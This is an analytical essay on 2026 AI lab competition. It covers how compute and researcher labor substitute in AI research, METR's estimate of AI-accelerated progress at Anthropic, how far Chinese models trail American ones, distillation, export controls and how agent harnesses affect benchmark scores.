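Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, agreed that only Opus 5.5 was ahead of the Wonder models on traditional benchmarks. But he was unsure whether Meta belonged in the top tier with OpenAI and Anthropic or in the second with Google and xAI. Four weeks later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

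Meta's small models compete on price. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) claims that Muse Ember matches Claude Haiku 5.5's best score at about a third of the cost, though Meta estimated Muse Ember's costs.

Llama 4 shows that a company can have many chips and still build a weak model. Meta's recovery is harder to interpret because the company changed its computing as well as its staff. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) says that the overhaul began 14 months before the release and that the company trained the new models at Prometheus, a gigawatt-scale data center.

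Meta also compared Muse Wonder Full with the earlier Muse Spark 1.3 on two sets of tasks, one it had focused on after pretraining and one it had not. When the two models scored the same on the first set, Muse Wonder Full scored higher on the second. Meta credits Muse Wonder Full's larger and stronger base model. Better researchers may have helped build that base model, but a lab without enough chips could not have trained it.

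Google had the opposite experience in 2026, when it lost several leading researchers but still took first place for a while with Gemini 4 Carbon. The researchers who left had probably done some of the work on Carbon, so their absence may affect later models more.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer chips?

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function, which gives the output from any combination of inputs. In a common version, research progress F depends on compute K and labor L like this:

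F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ sets the relative importance of compute, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Economists call the function CES, for constant elasticity of substitution, because σ is the same for every mix of inputs. At σ = 0, K and L are like bicycle frames and pairs of wheels, and more of one is no use without more of the other. At σ = 1, the function becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), known as Cobb-Douglas. When σ is above 1, a lab can keep speeding up with more of either input alone.

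The table shows how much faster research becomes if compute stays the same and labor grows, with equal weights on both:

| σ | Ten times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× |
| 0.7 | 2.4× | 5× |
| 1 | 3.2× | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6× | No limit |

With equal weights, the same numbers apply to a lab that adds compute but no researchers. At σ = 0.7, adding only researchers or only compute can make research at most five times as fast, however much the lab adds.

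The value of 0.7 comes from manufacturing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by the research group Forethought, discusses an argument by Epoch AI that uses this value. Epoch found no good estimate for AI research and pointed to Oberfield and Raval's 2014 study of factories as an example from another industry. But chips may limit AI researchers more, or less, than machines limit factory workers.

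### One study, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They assumed that each lab chose the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research it wanted to do. In that case

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a lab will use 2^σ times as much compute per employee. The stronger the labs' response, the higher σ must be.

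This version gave σ = 2.58, which means that compute and researchers replace each other easily. But an experiment that was informative in 2016 may be far too small to reveal anything about a frontier model in 2024. So in a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute needed to train its models. This gave σ = −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and experiments can hardly replace each other at all.

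The two versions give different results because compute became cheaper while experiments became more expensive. If the price of a FLOP falls to a tenth but a frontier model needs 1,000 times as many, a near-frontier experiment costs 100 times as much. Over the period of the study, labs spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute. In the first version, this means they were shifting money toward an input that was getting cheaper, as companies do when one input can replace another. In the second, it means they kept spending more on an input whose price was rising, as companies do when they can't manage without it.

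The authors also varied the data and the method:

| Data or method | σ, counting compute | σ, counting experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The results in the first column are less stable than they need to be. Calculating compute prices differently puts σ just below 1, which would mean that adding labor alone could speed up research only up to a limit. Whitfill and Wu also note that if the first version were right, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate, but doing so changes the estimate completely.

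The second column is steadier, but it rests on worse data. The authors had no figures for each lab's research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, which makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant. A different constant ratio would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time could make the estimate badly wrong. Both versions also rely on only 27 observations and on headcounts that include sales and office staff.

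The history of AI fits the second version better. The compute used for the largest training runs grew by a factor of tens of millions between 2012 and 2023, and no lab's staff grew nearly that much. If raw compute and labor were strong complements, most of the additional compute would have been nearly useless. That problem disappears if what matters is the number of experiments, because the compute used in each experiment has also grown. However, the data end before AI systems did much research, and AI labor can grow much faster than a human staff.

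### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence on AI labor is METR's November 2026 assessment. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

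METR estimates that Anthropic has been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as it did from March 2024 until then. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's own capability index:

| Measurement | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| Range across other methods of analysis | 1.1–2.9× |
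| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make later progress look faster, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interprets this as AI making progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR thinks other causes probably contributed in late 2025, but it is confident that training compute did not start growing faster, as *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports.

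Outsiders cannot verify much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

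Anthropic has reasons to want both a high figure and a low one. Fast progress appeals to investors, but a doubling caused by AI meets a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

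Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times the earlier pace for the year. METR therefore does not seem to have been looking for a large effect. Mowshowitz concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could suggest a single jump with no lasting change in speed. The case for a faster trend depends on including internal models.

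Other labs have probably sped up too, not just Anthropic. If Anthropic's models had improved twice as fast for a year while OpenAI's kept to the old pace, Anthropic should have pulled well ahead, but the two companies' best models were roughly level on Epoch's index in November. AI assistance may therefore be speeding up all the leading labs more than it changes their order.

### How much research labor does AI add?

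To double the overall pace of progress, AI has to speed up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but not on this assessment, explains why:

1. Effective compute grows at the rate c + m, where c is the growth rate of training compute and m is that of the methods' efficiency.
2. If total growth doubles and c stays the same, methods have to improve at the rate 2(c + m) − c, which is c + 2m. That is 2 + c/m times the old rate. Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3 times corresponds to c being between half of m and equal to m.
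3. Progress in methods needs both labor and compute for experiments. In a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights and unchanged compute, a speed-up of s requires s² times the labor. Cotra widens the range for s to 2–3 because the inputs are uncertain, which gives 4 to 9 times the labor.
4. Improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more labor. Cotra guesses about 10 times.

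The third step depends on σ. At σ = 0.7, making methods improve 2.5 times as fast takes about 12 times the labor. At σ = 0.5, no amount of labor would be enough, because adding labor can at most double the rate of improvement. METR's result is therefore evidence against the strongest form of the compute bottleneck, unless Anthropic's compute for experiments also started growing faster.

Other evidence on labor is weaker. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times with internal models. But METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey in May for its sample size, question wording and framing. Earlier METR research also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

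Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled output per researcher, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with that conclusion.

A tenfold speed-up would be hard to reach if AI helped only with coding. If AI did 80% of a researcher's work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the researcher would be five times as productive. To be ten times as productive, the researcher could have no more than 10% of the work still going at its old speed. In Epoch's test of real work, models still struggled to pick out the key findings, and METR found that models can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. The true speed-up may therefore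 be well below tenfold, or AI may be helping researchers with judgment more than these results suggest.

Human judgment about which experiments to run could become more valuable for a while, because a researcher who directs a hundred AI agents can waste far more compute on a bad idea than one who writes the code alone. If models learn to choose experiments well, a lab will depend less on a few unusually good people.

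### When a compute lead becomes a lead in research labor

Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI's help with building smarter AI could turn "a temporary lead" into "a durable advantage". In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gains from such help were perhaps noticeable but not yet transformative. METR's estimate suggests the gains became large sooner than Epoch expected.

Forethought argues that automation will also make compute more valuable. While people do the research, more chips let a lab run more experiments but don't give it more researchers. Once AI does the research, more chips can provide both. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) makes this case for the United States against China, and puts a leading American lab's compute at about 3.5 times that of a Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this would make the American lab's research about 1.9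 times as fast if their models were equally capable. The gain is less than 3.5 times because researchers working in parallel duplicate work and have to wait for one another's results.

Going from 3.5 to 1.9 means that research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. The effect of automation is clearer when the same allowance for parallel work is applied to Tadepalli's simple model, which gives labor an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45:

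| Who does the research | Faster research from doubling the compute |
|---|---|
| People only | 17% |
| AI only | 43% |

The advantage would be smaller between the leading American labs. OpenAI had about 46% more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025. If equally capable models had done all the research at both labs, OpenAI would have advanced about 21% faster, gaining about two and a half months on Anthropic every year. That gain would be substantial because leads in capability often last only a few months.

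The condition of equal capability matters because a better model also does better research. A lab with fewer chips but a stronger internal model could still move faster, as Anthropic may have done in 2026. Labs also need chips to serve customers, and a lab that diverts those chips to run more AI researchers loses revenue it could have spent on its next data center.

Tasks that AI can't do would also limit the benefit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of tasks that depend on one another, some of which only people can perform. In this model, better technology gives the lab more AI labor from the same chips and reduces the share of tasks that need people. More AI labor alone leaves the lab waiting for its human staff, so more chips would help much less than Parrack's calculation implies.

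Parrack also considers objections that concern countries more than companies. China might pool its compute in one project while American companies keep theirs separate. If the United States has nine times as much compute as China and the largest American lab has a quarter of it, that lab would have 2.25 times as much as the Chinese project, and by the square-root rule its research would be only 1.5 times as fast. Dan Wang puts the national ratio at about seven to one, which would reduce the lab's speed advantage to about 1.3 times. Export controls on chips might also fail, or the United States might accidentally lose its lead while deliberately slowing down.

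### Do experiments still hold research back?

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific bottlenecks. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says the assessment changed his mind only slightly about compute. He takes it as evidence against the extreme view that more research labor hardly helps unless compute also grows faster. He finds it more plausible that limited compute will stop the speed-up at several times today's pace. The assessment doesn't test this more moderate view, because the pace of progress has only doubled so far.

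In a guest post for Epoch AI, Josephson argues that much depends on whether researchers can find the important improvements with small models. If they can, AI researchers could test thousands of ideas on a modest number of chips. If the improvements appear only in large runs, as the gain from Transformers largely did, each test uses a large share of a lab's chips, perhaps for weeks.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* lists two main obstacles to rapid self-improvement, the same shortage of experiments and the months it could take to train each new generation of models. It describes workarounds for both as plausible. For example, better algorithms could let a lab run the same experiment on fewer chips. But Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms make frontier training and research more efficient by the same proportion, so a lab that uses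 the savings to train a stronger model can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. A lab gains experiments only if it limits the size of its frontier runs or gets better at predicting large-scale results from small tests.

Anthropic may already be doing some of this, since it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP and kept most of its compute for R&D. It still paid high prices for short-term capacity in the third quarter of 2026. Some of those chips served customers, but if its AI researchers had made experiments use much less compute, Anthropic would have had less need to rent so many.

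## Can a lab with a tenth of the compute keep up?

Chinese developers are the best test of whether a lab can make up for a shortage of chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projects that at the end of 2026 the top five American labs will have about ten times as much compute as the top five Chinese labs. Chinese labs also publish most of the best open-weight models, so the gap between Chinese and American models largely overlaps with the gap between open and closed ones.

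The ratio depends on what is being compared. Parrack puts it at nine to one between whole countries and 3.5 to one between single leading labs. The gap is wider for smaller developers. Epoch AI notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Even China's largest technology companies spend less than their American rivals. Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

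### How many months behind?

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Open-weight models were somewhat closer in early 2026, when Epoch AI (2026) put them four months behind closed ones.

Government testers have found similar or larger gaps. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind in April. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports a gap of 4 to 7 months in hacking skills, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The narrowing may not have lasted, because in October Epoch AI put the best open-weight model 6 to 7 months behind on its own cybersecurity index.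 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a seven-month gap on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports the smallest of these figures. On the Artificial Analysis index, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

| Test | Models behind the frontier | Gap in months | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, since 2023 | Chinese | 7 on average | Epoch AI |
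| ECI, January to May 2026 | Open-weight | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| Nine benchmarks in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | CAISI |
| Hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4–7 | AISI |
| Cybersecurity index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 | Epoch AI |
| Artificial Analysis index | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |

Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, concludes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models has effectively closed. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* cites this finding and the rise of Chinese models into the top five on LMArena, which ranks models by human votes and was formerly called Chatbot Arena. None of them had taken and held first place.

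Rankings by human votes, such as LMArena, make gaps look small because most people ask questions that many models answer well. Voters preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the two are 4 to 6 points apart on the ECI, or four or five months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. A Chinese model could be equally far behind and still look almost level on LMArena.

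The choice of tests matters as well. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek picked for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. CAISI's results confirm this for math but not for tests whose questions are not public:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (math, public) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
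| SMT 2025 (math, public) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (rewriting software, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |

All three models score close to the maximum on the math tests, so those tests barely distinguish them. Developers can also train for the style of a public test. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes its figure of eight months more credible than DeepSeek's figure of two, though CAISI is part of the US government, which is competing with China.

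People who agree on the scores can still disagree about how many months Chinese models trail US ones. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI in April 2026. Gemini 3 Pro had scored slightly higher five months earlier, and GPT-5 Pro had scored slightly lower more than six months earlier, so the estimated lag depends on which model is used for comparison. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that comparing a model with the one just above it biases the estimate in one direction, while comparing it with the one just below biases it in the other, and prefers to fit smooth lines to both countries' models.

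A model can also match a recent closed model and still be far below the best one. When GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 with a score of 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. Similarly, the four-month ECI gap was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the frontier rate Epoch AI measured.

A lag of six to nine months is a reasonable estimate for the second half of 2026. Dan Wang gives that range in Freedom Frequency, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026) gives six to eight. But if progress speeds up, the same lag in months means a growing gap in ability. METR's time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, so a model seven months behind can handle tasks only about a quarter as long.

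### From DeepSeek-R1 to Kimi K3

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1. R1 slightly outscored o1 on AIME 2024, a math competition (79.8% to 79.2%), and on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test (49.2% to 48.9%). Stock markets reacted sharply to the idea that a Chinese lab could match OpenAI with far fewer chips. On the broader ECI, R1 was about 3 points behind o1.

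Epoch estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and o1 about 4 × 10^25, ten times as much. The R1 figure is fairly solid because DeepSeek published the model's size and the amount of text it trained on. The o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little compute after pretraining, and outside estimates of GPT-4o's size differ more than threefold. Both figures leave out the compute used for experiments. Epoch also thinks many claims about R1's low cost are exaggerated.

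Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 fit the tenfold comparison better than R1 and o1 do. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, and it scored 148.2 on the ECI with about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. GPT-5 had scored 150 almost six months earlier with about 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, or 11 times as much, though Epoch marks that estimate as speculative too. If methods become 3 to 10 times as efficient each year, six months of progress explains a factor of about 2 or 3. The remaining factor of 4 to 7 must come from some other advantage or an error in the GPT-5 estimate.

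Chinese models have since become more useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Moonshot released K3 in July 2026 and claimed it was comparable to the best American models, including Claude Fable.

K3 did much worse than those models at hacking. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so the 28.5 measures what those models can do rather than what the public can get from them.

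The newest Chinese model, MiniMax M4, ranks somewhat below the leading American models overall but matches them in financial reasoning, according to *Where Does China Stand in the AI Competition?* (Baker, 2026). MiniMax designed it to work around limited computing power, and it is considerably slower on some tasks. Baker thinks Chinese models generally reach a given level about six months after the best American ones.

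### Inventing better methods

Epoch AI's Anson Ho considers three ways a lab with little compute could catch up: inventing better methods, copying other labs' methods, and training on the outputs of their models. Each closes the gap only if it helps that lab more than its rivals. If two labs both become three times as efficient, the one with ten times the compute still has ten times the effective compute.

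A shortage of chips gives researchers a strong reason to save compute. DeepSeek, for example, invented multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to keep track of the text it is working on. A lab with small training runs can also take more risk with an unusual design because a failure wastes less money, while a lab planning a run ten times as large may prefer a design it knows will work.

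But labs with more chips can test more ideas at larger scales and pay researchers more, so Ho thinks invention may favor them instead.

To overcome a tenfold compute gap through better methods alone, a lab would need methods one to two years ahead of its rivals', depending on how fast methods improve. The lead would last only until a larger lab adopted the same methods and trained a bigger model. Chinese labs make their methods easier to adopt by publishing their weights and many of their techniques.

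### Copying what works

Copying an improvement is cheaper than discovering it because a rival can skip many of the failed tests. If a lab spends $20 million on failed and successful tests for each improvement, a rival that learns which idea worked can reproduce it for perhaps $1 million or $2 million. The rival may learn this from a paper, a newly hired researcher or gossip.

A rough copy can also take less compute to train than the original. RoseTTAFold, the academic near-copy of AlphaFold 2, used about half as much training compute by Ho's estimate. It scored about 80% on a measure of structural accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

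Copying saves less than this suggests. A new model shows what is possible without revealing how it was made, so MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept improving. The savings also shrink as a lab catches up, because there is less left to copy.

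The labs with the most compute also copy other labs. Ho has heard that Anthropic reproduced the basic idea of reasoning models within about two weeks of o1's announcement. SpaceX, which has far more compute than Moonshot, now owns Cursor's Composer 2, which was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

One study Ho cites measured how much companies gain from one another's research. A 10% increase in R&D by other companies working on similar technology raised a company's market value by 2 to 3%. Market value is a poor measure of model quality, but an effect of that size does not suggest that copying can make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

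### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation is the method most likely to favor the lab with less compute. In its original form, a small model (the student) learns to match the probabilities that a larger model (the teacher) assigns to every possible next token. A competitor usually sees only the teacher's text, but can still train a student on it. The student gets worked examples of good reasoning without having to discover them by trial and error, which is the compute-intensive part of RL.

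DeepSeek tested this by training several sizes of Qwen2.5, Alibaba's open-weight model, on 800,000 examples produced with R1. At roughly 5,000 tokens each, the examples total about 4 billion tokens, a tiny fraction of the 14.8 trillion used to pretrain R1's base model. GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
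| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Ho estimates that distillation reduces the pretraining compute needed for a given score by several times on GPQA and by hundreds of times or more on MATH. The smallest model still solves most MATH problems, but it scores only 9 points above random guessing on GPQA. Small models can learn a way of reasoning more easily than they can store a lot of knowledge.

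For broad ability, Ho guesses that distillation makes training several times as efficient. One piece of evidence is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers also used other improvements, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit for distillation. The other main example is OpenAI's mini models, which probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. These are savings in tokens and parameters, which don't translate directly into compute.

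American labs say their Chinese rivals distill on a large scale. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and said MiniMax had collected at least 10 million exchanges. At about 10,000 tokens per exchange, that would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used to train the Qwen models. Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, thinks this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's later training.

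The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has made a similar accusation, that Moonshot distilled from Anthropic to build K3, according to The Decoder. The Council on Foreign Relations says K3 often identifies itself as Claude and writes in a similar style. This suggests distillation, but a model can also pick up such habits from the many Claude outputs on the public web. The Decoder sees K3's poor hacking results as further support, since a distilled model may do well only at what its training examples cover. But a model would show the same weakness if its lab lacked the chips for long RL runs.

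The words a model tends to use are also inconclusive evidence of which other models' outputs it was trained on. One analysis of word use suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's. Ho is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, and has even heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

Anthropic's accusations also support a policy that would help it commercially. In July 2026 it said that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorized distillation, and it called for tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic argues in its policy paper on 2028 that America's main task is to avoid helping China catch up. The accusations could still be true, and OpenAI and Google have made them too.

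Distillation can bring a lab's model close to the teacher model's performance, but not past it. The lab still needs a good base model and its own RL, because a model learns to handle many kinds of tasks partly from its own mistakes. Leading labs can also keep their best models private or limit them to chosen customers, which leaves competitors with a weaker teacher.

### What a tenfold gap means in months

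Ho concludes that these routes together narrow a tenfold compute gap several times but probably don't close it. He calls his evidence limited, and most of it concerns distillation on a few benchmarks. A simple calculation gives a rough check. If one lab has R times the effective compute of another, and effective compute at both labs grows by a factor G each year, the second lab is behind by

months = 12 × ln R / ln G

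The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year. G is 15 if methods also become 3 times as efficient each year, and 50 if they become 10 times as efficient. The lowest value in the table, 10, applies if methods become 10 times as efficient each year but training runs stay the same size.

| Annual growth in effective compute (G) | Lag with a tenfold gap | Lag if other advantages narrow the gap to threefold |
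|---|---|---|
| 10× | 12 months | 6 months |
| 15× | 10 months | 5 months |
| 50× | 7 months | 3 months |

At the slower rates, a lag of seven months implies that Chinese labs have narrowed the gap in effective compute to a factor of about four or five, which agrees with Ho. At the fastest rate, a tenfold gap would produce the same lag even without copying or distillation. Either way, a lag of only a few months doesn't show that compute is unimportant, because the frontier moves so fast that even a tenfold disadvantage puts a lab less than a year behind.

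The calculation assumes that both sides' compute grows at the same rate. Epoch thinks this has been roughly true of total compute so far, but the largest American data centers now under construction could change that. Tang Jie, who leads Z.ai, has said the gap may be "actually widening".

### Chips and server memory

In November 2026, a new US export rule barred Chinese labs from renting Nvidia chips in other countries, which they had done legally until then, especially in Malaysia. These rentals had supplied up to a quarter of Chinese companies' computing power, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026). Losing a full quarter would turn a compute ratio of 10 to 1 into about 13 to 1, which by the formula above would add only about a month to the lag.

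Stricter enforcement would have a larger effect. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all the compute that Chinese companies can use, at home or abroad. Firm action against remote access, smuggling and exports of Nvidia's H200 would raise the 2027 ratio from 6 to 12, by its estimate, enough to add two or three months to the gap. By 2030 the ratio could reach 17 if Chinese chip production grows slowly, or fall to 5 if it grows quickly. If the US government instead lets Chinese companies rent chips through American cloud providers, Rhodium expects a ratio of 3 to 5 in 2030.

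The White House says that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. If so, K3 is weaker evidence of what a lab can do without the best chips, because Moonshot succeeded partly by getting around the shortage.

The type of server matters as well as the number of chips. A model can generate text quickly only if its weights sit in the memory of chips with very fast connections to one another. A server with eight H200s has about 1.1 terabytes of this memory, which fits a trillion parameters at one byte each but leaves little room for users' text. Nvidia's newer racks connect 72 chips and hold roughly 13 to 20 terabytes, so they can run models more than ten times as large. A lab can split a large model across several small servers, but data then travels over slower links, which usually makes the model slower or more expensive to run.

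This memory limit also affects training, because RL requires a model to generate enormous amounts of text. Export controls keep Nvidia's large racks out of China, and it is unclear how many comparable systems Huawei can build. For a while the largest Chinese models had about a trillion parameters, which suited the older servers. Tunguz (2026) lists two much larger models from July 2026, Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 with 2.4 trillion. Even at half a byte per parameter, K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes, more than an eight-chip H200 server can hold. K3 therefore needs more advanced hardware, which comes almost entirely from American companies.

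## Does the best model win the market, or do price, capacity and distribution?

Most customers buy a product built around a model. Its appeal also depends on the harness, connections to the customer's own files and programs, the price, and whether there are enough chips to keep the service running when demand is high. Some people never choose a model and use whatever comes with their phone or office software, such as Gemini on Android or Copilot in Microsoft Office. So a lab with a slightly weaker model could still outsell the lab with the best one.

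### The same model in different harnesses

A harness is the software around a model that determines what text the model receives, which tools it can use, and when it tries again or stops. The harness is the easiest of these factors to study because researchers can change it while keeping the model fixed.

Results from public leaderboards suggested that the harness matters a great deal. *The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) compared 64 pairs of results in which the same model took the same test in two harnesses. The median difference was 16 percentage points. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 6% of one set of programming tasks in a general-purpose harness and 54% in one built for programming. But many of the pairs compared a specialized harness with a generic one, and for some leaderboards Donahue used each model's best and worst results, which exaggerates the typical difference.

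Controlled experiments on newer models often find smaller effects from changing the harness. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 80 private coding tasks, in their developers' harnesses and in a neutral one. Opus solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in the neutral one, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's and 54.4% in the neutral one. Differences this small could easily be chance. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 software tasks, and only Inkling's score changed by more than two points.

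The harness made a much larger difference in *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a test of everyday jobs such as planning trips and comparing products. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 25 of 77 tasks satisfactorily in OpenAI's Codex but 10 in Qwen Code. The gap was smaller for the newer GPT-6 Sol.

| Experiment | Same model, different harnesses | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Arjmandi | About 1 point | 35 points between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, both in the neutral harness |
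| Dan and colleagues | 0.9 to 7.5 points | 6 to 12.5 points between the best and worst of three, depending on the harness |
| Huang and colleagues | 19.5 points for GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 points between Luna in Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code |

The model usually matters more than the harness, but the harness can change the order of close rivals. In Arjmandi's neutral harness, GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.8 by only 4.4 points. *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a test of building web pages, ranks GLM-5.3 second of five models in one harness and fifth in another. But in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 kept the same order in all three harness settings.

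*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely model rankings agree across different harnesses, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. Across nine benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.15 for a test of using websites to 0.85 for a test of reproducing scientific results. Yet Donahue found a smaller median change in score on the first test (8 points) than on the second (16 points). These findings are compatible because a harness that raises every model's score equally leaves their order unchanged, while small, uneven changes can reorder models with nearly equal scores.

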